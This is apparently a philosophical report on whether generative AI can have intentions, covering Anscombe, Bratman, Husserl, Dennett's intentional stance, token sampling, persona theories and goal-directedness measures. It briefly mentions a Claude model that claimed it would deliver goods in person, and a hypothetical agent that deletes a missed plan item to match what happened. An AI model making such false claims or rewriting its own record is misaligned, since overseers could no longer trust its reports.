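# Can Generative AI Have Intentions? The Intentional Stance, Composite Intentionality and Preter-intentionality

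## Meanings of intentionality, and how generative models produce their output

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of a thought, a sentence or a picture of being about something. Outside philosophy, most people associate the word with intending to do something. Both ideas come up in talk about generative AI, computer systems that produce text, pictures or sound on request. Users say that a chatbot wants to help, or that an image generator meant the sky to look threatening. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are true, useful though false, or confused, partly because "intentionality" has several meanings. Redaelli (2024), in *Dall’intenzionalità alla preterintenzionalità*, found that writers who credit machines with "technological intentionality" variously mean a machine's function, its directedness or an intention to act.

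The night before a job interview, a woman tells a chatbot that she is sure she will freeze. The chatbot replies that nerves are normal, that she has prepared well and that she will be fine. The next day she tells a friend that it tried to reassure her. If she wonders whether it did, she may be asking whether the words "your interview" in the reply were about her interview, whether the chatbot wrote the reply in order to calm her, or whether it was aware of her trouble at all, as a friend would have been. Someone can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

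### Aboutness, intention and directedness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives simple examples of aboutness: a belief that today is rainy is about the weather, and a wish that a mosquito would buzz off is about the mosquito. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, writing that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". In love, for example, something is loved, and in judgment something is affirmed or denied. The object need not exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but she could love Anna Karenina, who never existed. The same entry distinguishes intentionality from the similar-sounding "intensionality", with an s, which is a logical feature of words and sentences.

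Brentano also held that all mental states have aboutness and that nothing else does. If he was right, and the chatbot's reply really is about the interview, then the chatbot has a mind. But printed words and drawings are also about things, because people use them to convey their thoughts, and nobody thinks a printed page has a mind. For a chatbot, the problem of original and derived intentionality is whether its sentences are about things in their own right or only because people give them meaning.

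Intentions to act are mental states that have aboutness, as are beliefs, hopes and hatreds. Intentions differ from these other states in their role in bringing about actions. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather but has no goal.

The standard modern treatment is Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). She starts from the fact that one action has many true descriptions. A man who saws a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. He acts intentionally under some of these descriptions and not under others. Anscombe's test is to ask the man for his reason with the question "Why are you doing that?" The question does not apply under a given description if he can sincerely answer "I was not aware I was doing that."

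Anscombe's best-known case, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, concerns a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the source. His arm goes up and down, the pump clicks out a rhythm, a shadow falls on the rockery, and the people in the house will die. He performs a single action, though he may not know that he is beating out a rhythm. In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he pumps only for his wages and does not want to hurt anyone, yet carries on after learning of the poison. The entry concludes that he poisons the household intentionally without intending their deaths. "Intentionally" therefore covers more than "with the intention of", and claims that a machine did something intentionally should observe the same distinction.

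The chatbot's reply also has several descriptions. It is a string of some forty words, a piece of encouragement, and a forecast for which the chatbot had little evidence. If asked why it wrote that she would be fine, the chatbot will probably answer that it wanted to ease her nerves. On Anscombe's account, that answer would matter a good deal if it expressed practical knowledge, which is the knowledge agents have of what they are doing without observing themselves. But the chatbot produces its explanation as it produced the reply, by continuing the text of the conversation, and the explanation may have no connection with whatever produced the reply. Even so, a false explanation would not show that the reply was unintentional. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, objects that self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why.

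Speaks also discusses Anscombe's distinction between intending and predicting. "I am going to fail this exam" can express either. A student who is predicting will support the sentence with evidence ("I've failed every other one"), while a student who intends to fail will give a reason for wanting to ("I really want to annoy my parents"). A chatbot's "I am going to help you through this" has the same grammatical form, so its wording cannot show that the chatbot has an intention.

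The philosopher of action Michael Bratman explained intention in terms of planning for the future. "We are planning creatures," he wrote in *Two Faces of Intention*. On his view, intending something is more than wanting it most. An intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and serves as a starting point for working out means. It also rules out incompatible plans. A woman who intends to sit with a nervous friend on Tuesday evening cannot sensibly also plan to be on a flight then. Critics reply that people do plenty of things intentionally without a plan, such as waving an arm on the spur of the moment. The lack of a plan behind a single chatbot reply is therefore weak evidence that the reply was unintended.

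Directedness, the remaining sense, comes from Edmund Husserl, Brentano's student and the founder of phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. For Husserl, conscious experience is inherently directed at objects. He separated an experience's "matter" (what it is about, and as what) from its "quality" (whether one doubts it, hopes for it or believes it). Hoping that it rains and denying that it rains have the same matter but different qualities. Two experiences can also share both matter and quality and still differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives the example of a passport in a desk drawer. I can think that it is there, or open the drawer and see it. The object, matter and quality are the same, but when I see the passport, I have it before me in person. In this report, "directedness" means this relation of an experiencing being to its world,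 which the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek later extended to artefacts.

Everyday cases show that the three meanings are distinct. The sentence "The passport is in the drawer" is about a passport, but the sentence doesn't experience one. Someone looking at the passport is directed toward it but may not intend to do anything with it. A jury can decide whether a defendant meant to start a fire without any theory of how words refer to fires. An example from Anscombe, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, distinguishes aboutness from intention. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may match word for word and be about the same goods, but only the shopper's list expresses an intention. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the shopper's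 mistake is in what he did, while the detective's is in what he wrote.

### How a language model writes

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that processes tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the steps. The network converts each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In "The cat sat on the", for example, the list for "sat" can reflect that a cat did the sitting. The network then uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token that could come next, giving "mat" a high score and "aardvark" a low one.

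Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. Suppose the reply to the nervous woman so far reads "Tomorrow you will be" and, for simplicity, that there are only three candidate tokens: "fine" with a score of 2, "ready" with 1 and "late" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature doubles the scores before exponentiation, which raises the probability of "fine" to about 0.87.

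| Temperature | "fine" (score 2) | "ready" (score 1) | "late" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the ratio between any two candidates' probabilities, which equals exp((z_i − z_j)/T), but not the candidates' order. The token "fine" is 2.7 times as probable as "ready" at T = 1 and 7.4 times as probable at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token gets almost all the probability, and at very high temperatures the candidates become almost equally likely.

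The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, it can take a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "fine" if the number is below 0.67, "ready" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "late" otherwise. It adds the chosen token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The random numbers usually come from an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the program writes the same reply again, unless small numerical differences between machines change the result.

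In this toy case, about one woman in eleven would read that she will be late tomorrow. The network computed the same scores for her as for the women who read that they would be fine. The difference came from the random draw, and some authors think this bears on whether anyone intended the result.

### How an image model makes a picture

Many text-to-image systems use a method called diffusion. To train one, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this with an enormous number of pictures and at every level of noise, from light grain to complete static.

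To make a new picture, the program starts from static alone, a grid of random numbers with no picture underneath. The network estimates which part of the grid is noise, just as it did in training, and the program removes a portion of that estimate. After some dozens of rounds a picture has formed, usually the broad layout first and the fine texture last. The user's prompt, converted into numbers, enters the calculation in every round. To strengthen its influence, many programs make two estimates per round, one with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerate the difference:

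estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w above 1 the picture follows the prompt more closely, generally at some cost in variety.

The seed fixes the opening static. The prompt "A harbour at dusk" may produce fishing boats under a clear sky with one seed and a single ferry under black cloud with another. A user who gets the black cloud may say that the system meant the sky to look threatening, although the prompt was the same both times and the difference in weather came from the static. Designers want this kind of variety. Redaelli makes the point about an older design, the generative adversarial network, in which two networks compete. Its programmers cannot know the final images in advance, and they build it that way on purpose when they want original content. Some other image systems generate a picture token by token instead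 of using diffusion, much as a language model generates a reply.

### What might have the intention

When a user says of a chatbot, "It tried to reassure me", "it" could refer to several different things because of how developers build chatbots. In pre-training, they feed the network large quantities of existing text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts each next token better. Given Tolstoy's "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", it learns to make "way" more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any document but does not yet converse well. In later training, people or other AI systems rate its replies, and an optimisation procedure turns the ratings into a reward and adjusts the weights to make higher-reward replies more probable. If soothing answers to nervous users get high ratings, the network becomes more likely to produce them.

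The trained network is probably a poor candidate for the thing that has intentions, although it is the obvious one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model in this sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. The same weights that produce comforting words for the interviewee will also produce a bully's dialogue if a novelist asks for it.

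Intentions are easier to attribute to the character that a network plays than to the network itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a network has to model what David believes and wants, but readers can discuss David's motives without supposing that the network shares them. On their view, later training refines one such character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. In one of their examples, a Claude model running a vending-machine business generated a message telling a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody could have made that delivery, so the message is absurd as a statement about the network, but it makes sense as a line for a character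 modelled on humans.

Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and say they are unsure how complete their account is. There is some physical evidence that the character is more than a manner of speaking. In Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, researchers compared the internal states of three models as they played many roles, and the direction that explained most of the variation ran from consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts and hermits at the other. These measurements don't show whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with anything like aims. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter companion piece, lists as unresolved whether later training also gives the network goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text.

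The intention could also be tied to a single conversation. Of the older proposals, Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. The hardware itself is unsuitable because one chip may handle many users' conversations at once and one conversation may move between data centres. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation's thread of memory, which survives even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

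Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on sentience, thinks that only the transcript persists through a conversation and that the lasting companion is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin respond that the network stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and that its attention mechanism uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. This is far more data than the visible text contains. But anyone with the weights and the transcript could recompute all of it, so Birch can reply that the stored results add speed but no new information.

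Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They locate it in the interaction between user and network, each of which keeps predicting the other. Two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard also predict each other, but the players' own minds explain the game, so there is no need to ascribe minds to the queen and the bard. Keeling and Street argue that a chat has no equally simple explanation, and that predicting it efficiently requires ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the character. Their argument depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best explains its behaviour, and they do not try to prove that view. They also leave open whether characters are conscious, so a character could have an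 intention to act while it remains unsettled whether it has directedness in Husserl's sense.

Finally, developers can put the network inside a program that carries out its commands. The network writes a command, such as a database search or an email, and the program executes it and adds the result to the text, from which the network continues. Engineers call the whole arrangement an agent. Suppose a shop sets one up to reassure customers whose parcels are late, and it begins by writing a list: find the parcel, write to the customer, check again on Friday. The list stays in the text that the network processes at every later step, so it can steer those steps much as Bratman's plans do. Anscombe's example of the shopper suggests a test. If the agent misses the Friday check and then makes it late, the list is working like an expression of intention, but if it deletes the item to match what happened,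 the list is working like the detective's record. The chatbot on the eve of the interview offers hardly any evidence of this sort because it gave only one reply.

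## Dennett's intentional stance

Keeling and Street base their case for minds in chatbot characters on interpretationism, a view that the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed over the next two decades. Dennett starts with the problem of predicting what a thing will do, and his main example is a chess-playing computer. An opponent can try to predict its next move with any of three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

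From the physical stance, she predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of her last move through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for anyone to handle. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

From the design stance, she ignores the machine's materials and relies on what its parts are for. If she knows the program, she can predict the machine's move by following the instructions with pencil and paper, as long as nothing in the machine breaks. She can do this at several levels of abstraction, where the smallest parts she considers might be routines that generate strategies, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors.

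From the intentional stance, a person playing chess against a computer assumes that the machine works and is well designed. She then asks which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning, the rules of chess and the machine's information about the board. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict their moves from the program, so taking this stance was an opponent's best hope of avoiding defeat.

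| Stance | Basis of the prediction | Applied to a thermostat | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Physical state and laws of nature | Cooling bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit | Wrong measurements or sums |
| Design | What the parts are for | Below the set temperature, it switches the boiler on | A breakdown |
| Intentional | Beliefs, desires and rationality | It wants 20 degrees, believes the room is at 17, and so starts the boiler | A breakdown or a poor design |

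One person can switch stances without contradiction, depending on whether she is playing against the computer, redesigning it or repairing it. Dennett capitalised "Intentional" in this paper to distinguish Brentano's sense of the word from the narrower sense of intending to act. Taking the intentional stance means ascribing states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. Someone playing against the computer can do this without having a view on whether it is conscious.

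The boundary between the design and intentional stances is less clear than the table suggests. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, imagine a man who asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and gets Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He may suppose that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan, or that one of its modules turned his words into the wrong text. The second explanation refers to internal representations, which are about something, but not to beliefs or desires. Larghi and Datteri call this a "folk-cognitivist" stance and concede that critics may see it as just the design stance. Engineers talk in a similar way when they discuss what a neural network "represents".

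### How the strategy works

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional strategy as a procedure for predicting what an object will do. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

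Suppose the chess computer could take her knight, but doing so would lead to the computer losing a rook. The computer has the whole board as input and can look several moves ahead, so it ought to believe that it will lose the rook if it takes the knight. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep the rook. So she predicts that it will not take the knight.

As a general rule, the predictor ascribes to a system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, which itself relies mostly on true beliefs. A man in a bar who falsely believes there is a snake on the next stool also believes, truly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. The basic desires she ascribes to people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. She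 begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate when predictions fail.

The procedure has to specify what the system *ought* to believe and want because behaviour alone cannot separate the two. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Dennett assumes that natural selection has made animals' beliefs and desires broadly appropriate to their surroundings. For a chess computer, the programmers have done the equivalent work.

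The strategy usually narrows the options without reducing them to one. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. An observer may be quite sure which side a politician's speech will take without being able to predict it word for word. Similarly, someone could predict that a chatbot will soothe a nervous interviewee without predicting its exact sentences.

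### Beliefs as real patterns

Dennett's 1971 paper reads much like instrumentalism, the view that beliefs and desires are convenient fictions that people keep because they help with prediction. It defines intentional systems as things whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing beliefs to them, and adds that meeting this definition does not mean they really have any. By 1981 Dennett was claiming, more strongly, that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He called himself both a realist and an interpretationist, because people can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

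Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett's view. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict human behaviour particle by particle, without appealing to beliefs or even to designs. To them, people would be like thermostats, so whether someone is a believer seems to depend on who is looking. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. But they would miss a real pattern in the world unless they also saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

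Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen and say that her caller is coming home within the hour, with the boss, and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. Without the concepts of belief and desire, he could not explain how the Earthling predicted so well from so little information. A listener at Oxford objected that a good enough Martian would also have predicted the Earthling's announcement, as a series of physical signals. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so isolated from the traffic had produced a true sentence about the car's arrival.

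In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit one, whether or not anybody has found it. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a sender can instead transmit the rule "ten black, then ten white" and a list of the dots that break it.

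Information theory shows how the saving shrinks with noise. If a fraction q of the dots break the rule at random, the most efficient list of exceptions takes on average about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, still fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot separately, so the bars are really there although the picture is messy. If half are wrong, nothing is saved and there is no pattern. Beliefs and desires can likewise form a real pattern in someone's conduct even if predictions based on them often fail.

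Dennett's more elaborate example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three such neighbours turns on, and every other cell turns off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying this rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and engineers could in principle assemble gliders and other patterns into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the computer's behaviour by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, but one who realised that it was playing chess could predict it well by working out White's best move. Someone who only updated cells would never notice the chess player, even though it consists entirely of cells.

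This position is milder than that of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures corresponding to them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks the pattern in behaviour is real whether or not such structures exist. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of objects but which physicists have good reason to take seriously. He also quotes Anscombe, who thought that an account of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions" and would be absurd as a report of actual mental processes.

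### What the stance adds to a thermostat

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature. But the rule "heat below the setting, otherwise stop" yields the same predictions with no more effort. Suppose a child holds an ice cube to the sensor in a warm room. From the intentional stance, the thermostat now falsely believes the room is cold and will start the boiler. The rule predicts this too. If a wire comes loose, both predictions fail. The rule also compresses the facts as well as talk of belief does, and both are far shorter than a log of every temperature and switch.

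The thermostat's beliefs also have very little content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and at most it "believes" that something is too F or too G. Its state is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler, and an engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train to regulate depth or speed instead.

Dennett then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the mechanism could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and its states become harder to interpret as about anything except the warmth of this room. He sees no moment at which real belief begins. He thinks a person differs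 from the thermostat in degree, but so greatly that understanding one tells us very little about the other.

### Lecterns, lookup tables and useful falsehoods

If a thermostat counts as an intentional system, perhaps everything does. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern at which he was speaking as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and invented beliefs and desires to fit.

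McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give the worry a mathematical form. They describe a system purely by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An interpretation consists of a goal and the surroundings the system supposedly believes it is in, and it is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of reaching that goal in those surroundings. Every system has a permissible interpretation, though some are trivial, since all behaviour is equally good when the goal is unreachable. They also prove that a behaviour can be the unique best for some goal and set of beliefs if and only if it is deterministic, so a lectern that "could" have moved but never does would qualify.

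The theorem doesn't refute Dennett, who requires a gain in prediction as well as a consistent story, but it does mean that only the gain in prediction can exclude lecterns. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

Ned Block's objection, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is based on an imaginary machine in which programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person, and the intentional stance would be as useful for predicting its replies as for predicting a person's. Block thought that it would nevertheless have the intelligence of a toaster,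 and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

Such a table could not exist. If each word in a hundred-word exchange had only ten sensible successors, the table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. This suggests a reply on behalf of Dennett, who points out that a small increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. The brain copes with this while remaining finite, compact and fast. Anything that really passed the test would therefore need some economical principles inside it, so good behaviour is strong evidence about inner workings.

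Block can accept all of this. His claim was about what intelligence is, so even a machine that no one could build is a counterexample. If believing something means only being predictable from the intentional stance, the lookup table has beliefs. A defender of Dennett must either accept this or add a condition on how the behaviour is produced, in which case the view is no longer purely about behaviour. The objection has less force for machines that people can build, including language models, but it is a reason to examine their internal workings as well as their output.

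Another objection is that a useful description can be false. Sailors have long navigated by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the earth, though no such sphere exists. Dennett answers that a description usually works because it is accurate about something real. A nautical chart helps a sailor off the coast of Maine more than a road map of Kansas does because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns.

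The celestial sphere doesn't quite fit this answer, because it works by getting the apparent motions of the stars right but is wrong about what produces them. Fodor would say the same of beliefs that matched someone's behaviour but nothing in the brain. The disagreement is over whether "belief" refers to the pattern in what someone does or to a cause behind it, and Dennett's examples establish only that the pattern exists. John Searle makes a separate objection, that a machine has this sort of aboutness only through its interpreters.

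Dennett also accepts that when two schemes for interpreting a person have equally good records overall, there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones have two such schemes for interpreting a woman named Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Similarly, one person might say that a chatbot tried to comfort its user and another that it tried to keep her talking. If both descriptions predict its replies equally well over the long run, Dennett would have to allow that neither is uniquely correct.

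### Agents and devices

Dennett never says how much better a prediction has to be. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn that question into a calculation. They leave the design stance aside and compare two kinds of model. A device model is a rule that takes inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent model consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should conclude, by Bayes' rule, that

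P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability that the agent models assigned in advance to the observed behaviour, with each possible goal weighted by its prior plausibility. M_d is the corresponding average for the device models.

Suppose a system makes ten moves, each with a probability of 0.8 under the agent model and 0.5 under the device model. Then M_g is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, and M_d is 0.5^10, or about 0.00098. The agent model's advantage of 1.6 to 1 on each move multiplies to odds of 1.6^10, or about 110 to 1 in favour of the agent, which is a probability of 0.99.

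The result depends on the observer's starting odds and on the best device rule the observer has. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against the system being an agent would end up at roughly even odds. If an engineer found a better device rule, one that gave each move a probability of 0.75, the odds from an equal start would fall from 110 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, even though the system's behavior had not changed.

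Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device models chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a gap of 6.9 corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

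| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The triangle that took the long way round was still classified as an agent, because few simple rules would have led it to such an awkward spot. A short rule covers everything the wall-follower does, though an onlooker might say that it wants to avoid walls. On another path, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned away to a different one. Agent models with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 on that path, much worse than the device models' 64.5. When the experimenters allowed agents to change goals occasionally,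 the agent score improved to 30.3, and the triangle was classified as an agent.

The comparison also explains why Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally short. They contrast it with the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is six words long. But the method takes only behaviour as evidence, so Block's table would score the same as a person who gave the same replies.

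*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that these tests covered only small gridworlds. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the choice between agent and device with a scale that measures how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts a system's decisions. On this scale, a mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so four times in five scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

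Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such numbers measure a property of the system. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The mouse then reaches the black hole as well by wandering at random as by heading straight for it, and whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They also ask which goal the original mouse has: this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. All three may predict the same steps. They conclude that the measures show only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, since he was also talking about fit, but he would insist that the degree of fit is a fact about the world.

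### Robots and levels of abstraction

The American philosopher John Sullins applies a similar test to moral questions in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He proposes three conditions for a robot to count as a moral agent. The robot must have significant autonomy from its programmers and operators. People must be able to explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to others, as a robot that cares for the elderly might. Sullins doesn't require the intention to be genuine in any deeper philosophical sense, or the robot to be a person. His second condition is stricter than Dennett's, since the ascription must be indispensable as well as useful.

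Sullins draws on Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that whether a system is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the choice of which of its features to observe. At a given level, a system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if it can also cause good or harm. Floridi and Sanders thought such systems could be accountable for what they do, meaning that people may censure, modify or remove them, without being responsible as human adults are.

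One of their examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses, which the computer scientist Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stands for a position and holds coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, and after each game adds beads for moves that led to a win and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. Someone who sees only the moves over many games sees the machine change how it plays, so at that level it adapts and counts as an agent. It isn't an agent at the level of someone who can also see the beads and the operator's instructions, because that person sees the same fixed rule applied in every game.

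Critics can object that the choice of level decides the answer in advance. Take a care robot that brings a man his pills and waits beside him until he has swallowed them. His daughter, who sees only this, may be able to explain it only by supposing that the robot means to keep him well. The technician who installed it can explain it with a timer and a sensor in the tray. Sullins's second condition therefore holds at the daughter's level but not at the technician's, although the robot is the same. Coeckelbergh's reply to Sullins instead concerned how robots appear to the people who deal with them.

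Floridi and Sanders answer that the choice of level is not a matter of taste. People choose a level for a purpose and can say which one they chose, so others can argue that it suits the purpose badly. This answer works well for prediction, because we can compare how well each level predicts what the robot does. The daughter and the technician can both predict its next action, and one of them may do better in a new situation, such as a power cut or a spilled glass of water. The answer works less well for blame. If the robot gives the man the wrong pills, the family can't decide whether to judge it at the daughter's level or the technician's by counting successful predictions, and they would need a moral reason for choosing one.

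## Whether language and image models fit the intentional stance

On Dennett's view, a chatbot has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well and no simpler description predicts it as well. In Goldstein and Levinstein's account of this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals, and it cannot have either without the other.

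If the chatbot wanted to calm the woman before her interview, we would expect it to try to calm her even if she had worded her worry differently or written in Spanish, and to change its approach if its first reply had upset her. A single soothing message doesn't show that it would do these things. We are justified in attributing the goal to the chatbot only if its behaviour serves that goal across many wordings and settings, and if doing so lets us predict something that we couldn't predict from "it continues text as its training made likely".

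### Everyday observation as evidence

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think it is easy to find evidence that ChatGPT has intentions. They start with what users observe, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers that it is Paris. They reason that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and therefore believes them. On their account, answering is also a speech act, and so an action, and actions come with intentions, which come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, but they leave aside whether it is conscious. They claim only that each step is a reasonable inference that would take strong contrary evidence to overturn, not that it holds by definition.

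They also argue against two common replies. A language model completes text, but that doesn't mean it *only* completes text, just as Michael Jordan isn't only a basketball player. Blunders also don't show that a model lacks a mind. Children make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody doubts that children have beliefs.

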